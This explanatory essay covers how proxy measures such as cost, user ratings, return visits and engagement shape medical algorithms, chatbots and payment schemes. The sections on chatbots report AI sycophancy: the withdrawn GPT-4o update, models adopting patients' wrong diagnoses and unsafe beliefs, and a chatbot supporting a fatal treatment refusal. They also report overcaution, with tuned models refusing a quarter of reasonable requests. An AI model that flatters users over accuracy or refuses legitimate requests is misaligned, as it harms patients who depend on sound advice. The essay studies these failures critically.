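Among people with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients' care cost $1,801 less a year than white patients' care, even though everyone in the study had insurance. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that some Black patients had more trouble getting to appointments or less trust in doctors, and that some doctors may have treated them differently. Whatever the cause, an algorithm that predicts cost accurately will tend to rank a Black patient below an equally ill white patient.

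The researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the gap disappeared. The Black share of automatically identified patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A new algorithm could not raise the share this much, because the simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have.

A more realistic test was to train three new models on the same records, changing only what each one predicted. The table shows who ranked in the top 3% under each model.

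| Training label | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The model trained on illness captured 41% more of the chronic conditions than the cost model did, and selected almost twice the share of Black patients. It was worse at finding expensive patients, so a buyer comparing the models by how accurately they predicted cost would have chosen the wrong one. Such comparisons were normal, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten widely used algorithms, including this one, the same way.

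Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health, it would have been 26.9%.

The manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the company on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

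The study gives strong evidence that the label changes which patients an algorithm selects, but weaker evidence about patient outcomes, because it did not test whether the newly selected patients would become healthier. The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It misses undiagnosed illnesses, and the sickest patients are not always those whom extra nursing helps most. But it is much closer than cost to the programme's purpose. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model had a similar flaw, since its label depended on billing codes.

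### Tuning a chatbot on user ratings

Developers don't train a chatbot to predict a single label, such as next year's cost. After the initial training on text, they train the language model further on examples of good replies. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt and receives a score for each, called a reward. Training then makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The reward can combine several signals, such as whether a reply is correct and safe and whether users like it.

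The weight given to each signal affects what the model does. In an invented example, someone who feels well asks whether they can stop taking their blood pressure tablets. The model writes two replies, and the developer gives each reply one score from 0 to 1 for accuracy and another for user approval.

| Reply | Accuracy | Approval | Reward if approval counts for 20% | Reward if approval counts for 60% |
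|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep taking them and speak to your doctor | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| You can probably stop if you feel well | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.51 | 0.73 |

Training favours the safe reply when approval has a weight of 20%, but favours the dangerous one when that weight exceeds about 53%, even though the model has the same information about blood pressure in both cases. A model's tendency to agree with or please the user at the expense of accuracy is called sycophancy.

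In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within four days because it was too sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that besides flattering people, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

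The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also says user feedback can favour more agreeable replies.

The explanation is plausible, and a company has little reason to invent this kind of mistake. But OpenAI called it an early assessment. The update changed several things, including how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations, and the account doesn't compare the model with and without the ratings, so we can't tell from it how much of the sycophancy came from them.

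Other research supports the idea that people reward agreement. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a 2023 Anthropic study of preference models, which developers train to predict which replies people will like. These models often scored a well-written reply that confirmed a user's misconception higher than a more accurate one that contradicted it.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In experiments with 2,405 participants, even one conversation with a sycophantic model made people less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. Participants still rated the agreeable models as higher in quality and trusted them more, according to PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior*. A company that chose between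 models using those ratings would have picked the one that gave worse advice. These experiments were about personal disputes, so they don't show how often patients would prefer bad medical advice.

### When patients push for the wrong answer

Researchers have tested medical sycophancy more directly by giving models requests or beliefs that are plainly wrong. *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used requests that treated a drug's generic and brand names as two different drugs. For example, a user might ask why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, a brand of acetaminophen. Earlier tests had shown that all five models in the study could match such names almost perfectly.

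GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and the smaller of two Llama 3 models complied with 47. The larger Llama model did best but rejected only 21. The models had the knowledge to spot the mistake, so a test of medical facts would not have revealed the problem.

Simple changes made the models much more likely to reject illogical requests. When the researchers told the models they could refuse and reminded them to recall the facts about each drug first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o rejected 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. Further training on 300 illogical requests raised GPT-4o mini's rejections from 12 to 100 out of 100 in a separate test on cancer drugs.

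The trained version of GPT-4o mini also complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests, and the trained Llama model with 12. Chen and colleagues consider this a successful balance, because the models explained their refusals and did about as well as before on general tests. Twenty requests are too few to give a precise rate, but if a chatbot turned down a quarter of reasonable requests, many patients would probably stop using it.

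Newer models resist pressure from patients better, though not completely. In *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), nine models diagnosed 1,391 written cases while a simulated patient insisted on a wrong diagnosis. The patient added no new symptoms, so the models had no medical reason to change their diagnosis. After three rounds of insistence, they had adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations.

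The result depended on how plausible the belief was. When the patient named a disease similar to the correct one, the models adopted it 32.1% of the time on average. The rates were 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the models that free users of two popular chatbots were getting. When the patient named a disease that the researchers had made up, Claude Sonnet 5 never adopted it and GPT-5.6 Luna did so 2.8% of the time. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, adopted the made-up disease in half of its conversations.

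Models can also abandon a diagnosis without adopting the one the patient suggests. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations in which the patient suggested a similar disease, usually to something other than that disease. Some of those changes may have been improvements, because most of the cases came from a difficult set on which models often get the first diagnosis wrong. Even so, a diagnosis is not very useful if it changes because the patient repeats themselves.

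Triage is a particular weakness. *MedPRESS* (Joy and Farhan, 2026) introduced 600 conversations in which a user holds an unsafe medical belief and presses the model to accept it, and tested 20 models, most of them small or openly available.

| What the user has just said | Replies that agree with the unsafe belief |
|---|---|
| Asks the question | 5.9% |
| Cites their own experience | 58.5% |
| Says that friends and family agree | 39.0% |
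| Cites articles or videos | 73.4% |
| Demands agreement | 75.7% |

At the dip in the middle, 46.3% of replies were noncommittal, so the dip isn't a recovery. Models were most likely to give in when users played down symptoms that needed medical attention. Telling the models not to be sycophantic lowered unsafe agreement over the whole conversation from 58.0% to 43.9%.

These rates probably overstate what happens in ordinary use. The users followed a script designed to apply more and more pressure, although a frightened person who wants to avoid hospital might well argue the same way. A reply with sensible warnings also counted as unsafe if it supported the belief. GPT-5.4 Mini did much better than average, at 21.9%. *SycoEval-EM* (2026) simulated patients demanding inappropriate care in an emergency department, and the 19 models it tested gave in at rates ranging from 0% to 100%. Models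 that were newer, larger or higher-scoring on standard medical tests were not consistently better.

Manoranjan and colleagues describe Joe Riley, an elderly man with leukaemia. In 2025, with a chatbot's support, he became convinced that he had a rare complication and that his doctor's treatment would make him worse. He refused the treatment until it was too late, and died of his cancer. Nobody can know how long he would have lived with treatment.

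None of these experiments varied the reward, so they do not show that user ratings caused the sycophancy. A model might also learn it from its original training text or from being trained to follow instructions. The experiments do show that developers can reduce sycophancy. MedGemma, a version of Gemma with extra medical training, changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations about a similar disease, compared with 79.2% for Gemma.

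### Choosing the version that brings people back

A success measure can affect a chatbot even if developers never use it in training. Companies often run A/B tests, in which they give different users different versions of a product and compare the results. In a hypothetical example, a company tests two versions of a symptom chatbot and releases one to a population that includes 200 people with emergencies.

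| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Users who come back | 30% | 36% |
| Emergencies directed to urgent care | 160 (80%) | 140 (70%) |
| Emergencies misdirected | 40 | 60 |

If the company chooses based on how many users return, it will release B and misdirect 20 more people, even if nobody intends this or knows about it.

The test makes the problem hard to see. Suppose the company tries each version on 2,000 users, 40 of whom have an emergency, and 600 users return to A while 720 return to B. Chance would almost never produce that difference. If the company checked, it would also see that A sent 32 of its 40 emergencies to urgent care and B sent 28, but chance could easily explain that. Every user provides data on return visits, but only a few provide data on emergencies, and the company must contact users afterwards to find out which ones had an emergency.

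Return visits and patient outcomes don't necessarily conflict. A company that uses return visits to choose between versions of a chatbot will tend to pick the safer one if people come back because the chatbot's earlier advice turned out to be right, but the more dangerous one if they come back because it reassures them. The company can't tell which is true unless it also measures patient outcomes.

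The withdrawn GPT-4o update is the best-documented real example. According to a New York Times investigation, engineers made many versions and narrowed them down to a few with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred a version known internally as HH and were more likely to return to it daily, four employees told the Times. The blog post *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* includes a longer extract from the investigation.

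The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought that HH "felt off" and was too eager to validate users and keep the conversation going, according to Khaleej Times' reprint of the investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. OpenAI confirmed that some expert testers had doubts, and said it released the update anyway because users had responded well. The company had no test for sycophancy to weigh against those results.

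So a live test helped a worse version get released. The case does not show how much the return visits mattered, since users also said they preferred HH. It also doesn't let us separate the effect of the A/B test from that of the reward, because the ratings may have made the model sycophantic before the test favoured it. OpenAI says it will now let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

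Other companies rarely describe how they choose between versions. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a forum post, argues that most A/B tests probably focus on return visits and engagement, because these are easier to measure than whether a chatbot helped and more closely tied to earnings. This is a reasonable guess, but it is not based on the companies' internal data.

A flawed test can also favour the wrong version for purely technical reasons. Some researchers use reinforcement learning to suggest treatments, such as the next dose of a drug. Doctors make these decisions at irregular times, but researchers often sort past records into fixed intervals to simplify training. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found in a simulated trial that models trained this way can perform badly when decisions come at unpredictable times. The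 usual tests on past records could not detect this weakness if researchers had sorted the test records the same way. A team that chose the version with the best test score could therefore take an unsafe model into a clinical trial.

### Competition between products

The advice people get can change even if no company alters its model, because people can switch products. Suppose one chatbot directs 80% of emergencies to urgent care and a more reassuring one directs 70%. If each has half of the users, 75% of emergencies get the right advice. If the more reassuring chatbot's share grows to 90% of users, the figure falls to 71%. The company losing users then has a reason to make its own chatbot more reassuring.

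The closest evidence for this also comes from OpenAI. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told employees that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen", according to the Times investigation as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. He said the newer, safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set several goals, including a 5% increase in daily users by the end of the year.

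This shows that a company can come under pressure when a safer version is less popular. It does not show that people left because the chatbot was safer, or that OpenAI made it less safe in response. A better test would follow several chatbots over time and check whether the more sycophantic ones took users from the others. Cheng and colleagues' findings make this seem likely for personal advice, but in health, some people may prefer a chatbot with a reputation for accuracy, particularly if a doctor or insurer recommends it.

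Competition works differently among hospitals. Since they often take whichever model comes with their record system, its vendor has less reason to improve it.

### Companion use and loneliness

Some people use chatbots for companionship as well as information. A company that judges success by daily use would count a user who talks to a chatbot for three hours every evening as a success. The Decoder reports that daily and weekly return rates became key measures of success for ChatGPT under Turley. Whether pursuing frequent use harms people depends partly on how heavy use affects them.

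According to a Times article on MIT Media Lab's website, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users in late 2024 and recruited 981 people to use the chatbot daily for a month. Participants who used it more each day tended to be lonelier and to socialise less by the end of the month.

But the researchers randomly assigned only the kind of chatbot, such as text or voice, and the kind of conversation, not how much people used it. As with health apps, heavy users may have been different to begin with, because lonely people may talk to a chatbot more. A chatbot might even make some people less lonely, though they would still be lonelier than people who rarely use one.

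Individual cases provide more direct evidence of harm. The Decoder reports that the Times found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases are a good reason to investigate, though some of the people might have had a crisis without the chatbot. To test whether pursuing daily use makes people lonelier, a company could remove reminders and invitations to keep talking for a random half of its users.

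### Alerts that a drug company paid for

In the cases so far, nobody seems to have intended to harm patients. But Practice Fusion, which made medical record software, deliberately designed a tool around a commercial measure. According to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2020), the company earned its money from drug advertising rather than software sales.

Practice Fusion, an electronic health records vendor, admitted that it had asked for and received kickbacks from a major opioid maker, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. For nearly $1 million, it agreed to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids. The drug company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it. Practice Fusion had promoted the deal by promising a good return from additional prescriptions. Prosecutors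 said the company's pain alerts conflicted with guidelines from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, according to Dorsey & Whitney.

Practice Fusion agreed in 2020 to pay $145 million to settle criminal and civil investigations. The civil settlement also covered 13 other arrangements for alerts to promote drug companies' products. The government alleged that drug companies chose which guidelines an alert followed, set the criteria for showing it and sometimes wrote its text. Practice Fusion did not admit to these other arrangements, and no court ruled on them.

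The case is very strong evidence of intent but weak evidence of the alerts' effect on prescribing. Doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts between 2014 and 2019, but many of those patients might have received the same drug anyway. The alerts also seem to have followed written criteria, so investigators could read the criteria and see their purpose. If a company instead trained a model to maximise prescriptions, the bias towards prescribing might be spread across millions of numerical weights, and investigators would have to infer it from the model's behaviour or the company's records.

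### Tests written by doctors

Developers measure more than user approval and return visits. OpenAI says it also rewards models for correct and safe answers, and tests them on health questions before release. In May 2025 it published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 realistic health conversations in 49 languages. It developed the test with 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*.

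For each conversation, doctors wrote criteria for a good reply and assigned points to each one, with negative points for harmful content. Another model checks which criteria a reply meets. National Law Review's *HealthBench* explains that doctors compared this model's grading with human judgement. In a simplified example, a reply about chest pain could earn 10 points for advising emergency care, 6 for explaining possible causes and 4 for using plain language, for a maximum score of 20.

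HealthBench scores rose quickly. OpenAI reported 32.0% for GPT-4o, 59.8% for its later o3 model and 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, which it released in August 2025. On the hardest questions, the score rose from 0% for GPT-4o to 46.2% for GPT-5. Doctors who wrote replies without AI scored lower than the best models available when HealthBench came out, though a doctor who answers briefly may leave out points that earn credit.

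OpenAI had strong reasons to attract users throughout this period, but its models became much better by a standard that doctors had written. This is good evidence against the view that commercial pressure simply makes chatbots worse at health. Companies also compete on such scores, so a good test can make competition benefit patients. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, Shah, a researcher connected with another medical test called MedHELM, praises the use of doctors' criteria and calls HealthBench "a great first step".

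HealthBench is still a proxy because it measures the quality of a written reply, not whether the patient understood it, followed it or recovered. In the example above, a reply that omitted the advice to seek emergency care but met the other criteria would score 50%, and an average over thousands of conversations could hide many such failures. Using the score as a reward would also favor replies that include every point that might appear in the criteria, even if this made the most important advice harder to find.

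Joy and Farhan add that tests like HealthBench mostly assume a cooperative user who wants accurate guidance. In their own test, models agreed with the unsafe belief in only 5.9% of first replies, so most would have looked safe if the conversation had stopped there.

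## Can payment and regulation reward patient outcomes instead?

If companies pursue whatever they are paid for, insurers could pay them for better health. Germany and the US Medicare programme have written rules that tie part of the price of digital care to measured results. By late 2026 it was still unclear whether either scheme made patients healthier, and both also reward some things other than patient outcomes.

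### Germany's apps on prescription

German doctors have been able to prescribe health apps, called DiGAs (*digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen*), since 2020, and statutory health insurers must pay for them. The maker must show regulators a "positive care effect", which can be a medical benefit or an improvement in how patients receive and manage their care. Permanent listing requires comparative studies, according to *Germany changes rules for digital health applications* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington.

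A maker without such a study can get a provisional listing for most kinds of app. Insurers then pay for the app while the maker collects evidence, normally for 12 months and at most 24. The insurers' national association, GKV-Spitzenverband (2026), reports what had happened by the end of 2025 to every app listed so far.

| Outcome | Apps |
|---|---|
| Had proof of benefit when first listed | 14 |
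| Listed provisionally, later made permanent | 34 |
| Listed provisionally, still collecting evidence | 10 |
| Listed provisionally, then removed | 16 |
| Total | 74 |

Of the 50 provisional apps that had received a decision, 16 (32%) were removed because their makers could not show a benefit. About one in five of the 34 that passed were accepted for a narrower use than the maker had wanted. Having to show a benefit is a much tougher test than US clearance, which most AI devices can get without evidence that patients do better.

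The trade association BVMed notes that even a provisional listing requires plausible signs of benefit, usually based on data. But about a third of these apps failed, so such signs are a weak guide to what a proper study will find.

Insurers paid for those 16 apps in the meantime, often at a high price. Makers set their own price for the first year, and it now averages €544 per quarter, compared with €227 for apps with a negotiated price. GKV-Spitzenverband estimates that high first-year prices have cost insurers €56 million that they cannot reclaim. Insurers can reclaim overpayments from later months, but some makers have gone bankrupt before repaying them.

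One group of insurers wants to abolish both free pricing and the current provisional listing, according to AOK-Bundesverband's *Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen* (2026). This would reduce spending on apps that turn out not to work. But 34 of the 48 permanently listed apps started with a provisional listing, and some of their makers might not have been able to pay for a trial without the income it provided. A lower price during the trial period would be a reasonable compromise, and GKV-Spitzenverband says several makers voluntarily cut theirs in 2025.

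Passing the test does not determine which apps patients get. Patients activated about 695,000 prescribed apps in 2025, and 44% of those activations were for a single obesity app. Its activations rose to 306,700 from 146,600 the year before. Oviva, the app's maker, says in its *Neuer GKV-Bericht* (2026) that the growth shows a large unmet need. GKV-Spitzenverband attributes unusually high volumes for some apps largely to intensive marketing and to services that help people obtain a prescription. Both explanations could be right, and activation counts don't measure how much weight patients lost.

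### What Germany counts as performance

From January 2026, German law requires at least 20% of an app's price to depend on performance. That is about €45 of the average negotiated price of €227. The industry association SVDGV says performance-based pay will take effect only in 2027, according to Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Digitalverband warnt vor neuen DiGA-Abschlägen* (2026). The two dates may refer to different steps, since makers and insurers first have to renegotiate their contracts.

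The measures are set out in Bundesgesetzblatt's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Digitale Gesundheitsanwendungen-Verordnung* (2026), the text of the regulation in Germany's law gazette.

| What the maker measures | How | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes and sessions per week, and how many people stop early | Records of use | First report due April 2027 |
| Satisfaction with the app | One voluntary survey, about halfway through | First report due April 2028 |
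| Self-reported health | One voluntary survey, near the end | First report due April 2028 |
| Symptoms of the specific illness | Voluntary surveys at the start and end | Surveys begin in January 2028 |

Germany counts engagement and satisfaction as performance, and regulators will have data on engagement a year before they have any on health. Makers and insurers negotiate the price of each app separately, so health could count more toward the price of some apps than others.

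The general health survey is also weak evidence, because patients answer it only once. If users of a back pain app rate their health at 60 out of 100 after three months, nobody can tell whether they started at 40 or at 70. The later surveys on specific illnesses will show a change, but without a comparison group they can't separate the app's effect from regression to the mean.

Because the surveys are voluntary, the people who answer may differ from those who don't. A diagnostics industry association makes this objection in Lobbyregister's *Ausgestaltung der DiGA-Verordnung* (2026). To limit this problem, the regulation includes people who stopped using the app and requires makers to report the response rate. If only 15% of users answer, buyers will at least know to be careful with the results.

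Insurers and makers both dislike the new rules. GKV-Spitzenverband, the insurers' association, says they add bureaucracy without producing useful information. The complaint about usefulness seems more justified than the one about bureaucracy. In its draft, the health ministry (Bundesgesundheitsministerium) estimated that collecting and submitting the data would cost all makers together €57,000 a year, plus €183,000 to set up. Even if the annual cost were ten times higher, it would be less than 1% of the €170 million or more that insurers spent on these apps in 2025. But data collected this cheaply can't show whether an app works.

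A newer proposal would make an app's price depend even more on engagement. Deutsches Ärzteblatt reports that, from January 2027, an amendment to an emergency care bill would reduce the price by the percentage of users who stop using the app within 28 days. If 30% stopped, the price would fall from €227 to about €159. That €68 reduction is larger than the €45 that the law requires to depend on performance. *Bundestag verabschiedet Reform der Notfallversorgung* (Hausding, 2026) reports that parliament passed the bill on 15 October. It is unclear whether the final version included the price cut.

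Insurers have a fair reason to want such a rule, because they shouldn't have to pay for three months of an app that someone opened twice. SVDGV replies that some people reach their treatment goal quickly, while others stop because they go into hospital. The rule would also reward a maker for sending reminders until day 29, whether or not they improved anyone's health. AOK-Bundesverband suggests a compulsory trial period of at least 14 days, which might avoid some of the waste while putting less pressure on makers to keep people using an app they no longer need.

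### Medicare's ACCESS model

Medicare's new ACCESS programme puts much more money at stake and leaves engagement out of its performance targets. The ten-year voluntary programme is for organisations that use technology, such as apps and remote monitoring, to treat chronic illness. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets out the rules in its *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications*. An organisation receives a fixed payment per patient for 12 months of care and can choose how to provide it.

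| Track | Who qualifies | Main targets | Kind of measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early cardio-kidney-metabolic | People with high blood pressure, or at least two of: abnormal blood fats, excess weight, prediabetes | Blood pressure, cholesterol, weight and HbA1c | Surrogate outcomes |
| Cardio-kidney-metabolic | People with diabetes, chronic kidney disease or narrowed arteries | The same four | Surrogate outcomes |
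| Musculoskeletal | People with long-lasting muscle or joint pain | Pain and physical function | Patient outcomes, self-reported |
| Behavioural health | People with depression or anxiety | Symptoms | Patient outcomes, self-reported |

In the first two tracks, patients can meet a target by improving enough or by having a good reading at the end of the year. For example, someone with high blood pressure could lower their systolic pressure by 10 mmHg or end the year below 130 mmHg.

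Drug trials support the blood pressure target more strongly than the HbA1c target, at least if patients reach it with drugs similar to those tested. The ACCORD trial suggests that treating people intensively to reach a target can do harm. CMS says it will watch for excessive treatment and may remove organisations that persistently overtreat.

CMS pays half of the annual amount during the year and withholds the other half until it has the results. To receive the full amount, an organisation needs at least 50% of its patients to meet every target that applies to them. If fewer do, it receives a proportionate share, but never less than half.

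| Patients who meet all their targets | Share of full payment |
|---|---|
| 80% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 40% | 80% |
| 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% |

If the annual payment were $400, an organisation with 1,000 patients would lose $80,000 if only 40% of them met their targets. This is a strong incentive, but it applies only to success rates between 25% and 50%. An organisation that raises its rate from 50% to 80% earns nothing extra for the additional 300 patients who meet their targets. There is also no further loss of payment if the rate falls from 25% to 10%, though CMS may expel the organisation. CMS says it will raise the threshold each year an organisation takes part and publish each organisation's results, which should give successful ones some reason to keep improving.

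The difficulty of meeting every target is easy to underestimate. If 80% of patients met each of four targets, and meeting one made a patient no more or less likely to meet the others, only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 41% would meet all four. In practice, the figure would be higher because the targets are related. For example, someone who loses weight often lowers their blood pressure too.

A second rule protects Medicare from paying twice. At least 90% of an organisation's patients must not receive certain duplicate services elsewhere, such as a new physical therapy assessment for back pain that the organisation is already treating. If the organisation misses this threshold, CMS can reduce its payment by up to 25% of the full amount, but applies only the larger of the two rules' reductions.

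CMS scheduled the first ACCESS care periods to start on July 5, 2026, so none can finish before July 2027. Until then, ACCESS cannot be cited as proof that paying for outcomes works. RACmonitor's *More Details on CMS ACCESS Model Emerge as Implementation Looms* reports that organisations that missed the April deadline could apply to start in January 2027.

### Earning full payment without helping anyone

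An organisation can do well under this kind of scheme by enrolling people who are likely to improve anyway. In a hypothetical example, 60% of "easy" patients would meet their targets without any programme, compared with only 20% of "hard" patients. The easy patients might have had an unusually high reading on the day they joined, or their doctor might have just prescribed a new drug.

Company A's programme does nothing, while Company B's raises every patient's chance of success by 15 percentage points.

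| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy patients | 800 | 200 |
| Hard patients | 200 | 800 |
| Would meet targets without a programme | 520 | 280 |
| Meet targets with the programme | 520 | 430 |
| Additional patients helped | 0 | 150 |
| Share of full payment under the ACCESS formula | 100% | 86% |

Company A earns more even though it has helped nobody. It could do this without lying or breaking a rule, by advertising at pharmacies where people have just had a high blood pressure reading. It might not know that its programme doesn't work.

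Company B could also reach the threshold by losing touch with patients. CMS describes the success rate as a share of completed care periods, which suggests that people who leave early don't count. If 150 patients who were going to miss their targets dropped out, B's success rate would rise from 43% to 51% (430 ÷ 850), and it would get full payment for the remaining patients. CMS allows an organisation to drop patients only for limited reasons, such as the patient moving away or loss of contact "despite good-faith efforts", but those efforts are hard to verify.

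A randomised comparison group is the most complete answer to selective enrolment. If a random half of each company's applicants had to wait a year, 52% of A's waiting patients and 28% of B's would meet their targets anyway. An insurer could then pay for the difference between treated and waiting patients, which is zero for A and 15 points for B. However, some people would wait for care that might help them, and small companies would get unreliable results. Detecting B's 15-point benefit would take about 160 people in each group, and a 5-point benefit would take more than 1,300.

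Medicare could avoid the waiting list by randomly choosing which eligible people to invite. It already has records of hospital stays and deaths for the people it doesn't invite, so it could compare patient outcomes as well as surrogates. But most people would probably ignore the invitation. If one in ten accepted, the average effect would be a tenth as large, and the study would need about 100 times as many people, which a national insurer could manage but few companies could.

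Risk adjustment is cheaper. The insurer estimates how many of a company's patients would normally meet their targets, given their age, illnesses and starting readings, and judges the company against that figure. This would expose Company A if easy patients differ from hard ones in ways that appear in their records, but not if they differ in something like motivation, which is rarely recorded. CMS plans to risk-adjust the results it publishes, but its payment formula compares the unadjusted percentage with the threshold, so Company A could look mediocre in the public directory and still receive full payment.

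Random audits can catch false readings. If auditors remeasure 50 of a company's patients and 10% of its reported successes are false, they have a 99% chance of including at least one false success. If only 1% are false, the chance is about 39%. One discrepancy doesn't prove fraud, because blood pressure varies from day to day. Audits cost little because they involve few patients, but Company A would pass every audit, since its patients really did improve.

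### NICE and early use in England

England has mostly tried to influence what the NHS buys rather than tie the price to results. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, extended its evidence standards framework for digital products to AI in 2022. NICE expects more evidence when a mistake could do more harm. An appointment-scheduling tool needs little evidence, while the maker of a tool that diagnoses or treats people should have a study comparing it with existing care. The standards guide buyers and companies but are not a legal condition of sale.

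NICE also reviews promising products before the evidence is complete, through early-use assessments (formerly early value assessments). It can recommend a product for a limited period, on condition that the NHS and the company collect specified evidence. In January 2025 it did this for four AI tools that help clinicians spot broken bones on X-rays. A clinician still looks at every X-ray, which limits the danger if the software is wrong.

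NICE has also turned products down. In 2023 it concluded that AI for reading chest X-rays of people with suspected lung cancer needed more research before routine use. The potential benefit was large, but it was very uncertain whether patients would be diagnosed sooner.

Conditional approval resembles Germany's provisional listing and has the same weakness. Once hospitals have installed a tool and trained staff on it, they may be reluctant to remove it, and the company has less reason to hurry with a study that could go badly. Germany's rule is stricter because an app is supposed to lose its listing if the company doesn't produce the evidence, although GKV-Spitzenverband says some apps have stayed listed past the 24-month limit because of lawsuits.

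Faster studies would shorten this uncertain period. *Making rapid evaluation of AI in health care a reality* (Ereira, 2026) describes the Health Foundation's work with stakeholders on the rapid evaluation of AI tools. The foundation is an independent British charity and has no product to sell. A faster evaluation will help patients only if it still measures something that matters to them.

### Breast screening in Sweden and clinics in Kenya

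Two large trials show that researchers can test AI on real patients without stopping ordinary care. Sweden's MASAI trial enrolled women who were already attending breast screening. Software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists usually read every scan, but in the trial one radiologist read most scans and two read only those with the highest score.

The researchers began enrolment in April 2021 and published an early safety analysis of 80,000 women by August 2023, before the trial ended. In later results, screening found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other group. Some of the 76 additional cancers might never have caused harm, since 23 had not yet spread into surrounding tissue.

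*The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026. They covered cancers that women discovered between screening rounds, which are a better test because they often grow quickly.

| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer given a normal result | 98.5% | 98.5% |

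The rate of these cancers was 12% lower with AI, but chance could explain the difference (95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher). The study was designed to show that the rate was not more than 20% higher with AI, and it did. Because AI also greatly reduced radiologists' reading work, a screening programme has good reason to adopt it even if it saves no additional lives. Showing that AI reduces deaths would take many more years and possibly more women.

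Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, tested AI Consult, an assistant it built with OpenAI's models. The assistant reviews a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal depending on how serious a problem it finds. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues from Penda and OpenAI compared clinicians with and without the assistant across 39,849 visits. Doctors reviewing a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with AI Consult.

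These results are impressive, but they describe what clinicians wrote down. When the researchers asked patients, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain.

The later randomised trial by Agweyu and colleagues, also at Penda, used treatment failure within 14 days as its main outcome and found no clear benefit, although a hospital that had read only the 2025 study might reasonably have expected one.

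The assistant may still be useful, because the trial was too small to reliably detect a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%. That would take almost 11,000 patients in each group, and more after accounting for similar results among patients of the same clinician. The trial had about 4,700 in each. Penda deserves credit for agreeing to a test that could have embarrassed it. The obvious next step is a larger trial in several clinic networks.

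### Testing software that changes every month

Companies often object that a trial takes years while their software changes every month, so the results apply to a product that no longer exists. This is partly true. The Sweetch app, for example, was updated during its trial. Language models are also improving so quickly that a negative result from 2024 is weak evidence of what a chatbot can do in late 2026.

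However, a company that dismisses an unfavourable trial because the software has since changed can't keep quoting a favourable one from the same year. The objection is also less convincing for products that change slowly. More than 100 health care organisations were still using version 1 of Epic's sepsis model about seven years after its release, which was ample time for a trial.

Trials can also be much faster than people assume if patients join quickly and the outcome occurs soon. Penda's trial measured its outcome at 14 days. Detecting even a small fall in treatment failure, from 2.0% to 1.8%, would take about 73,000 patients in each group, but a network with 150,000 visits a month could enrol them in a month and have the result two weeks later. Consumer chatbots have far more users than that, and their makers already randomly assign people to different versions. They would still need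 to ask a sample of those users what happened to their health.

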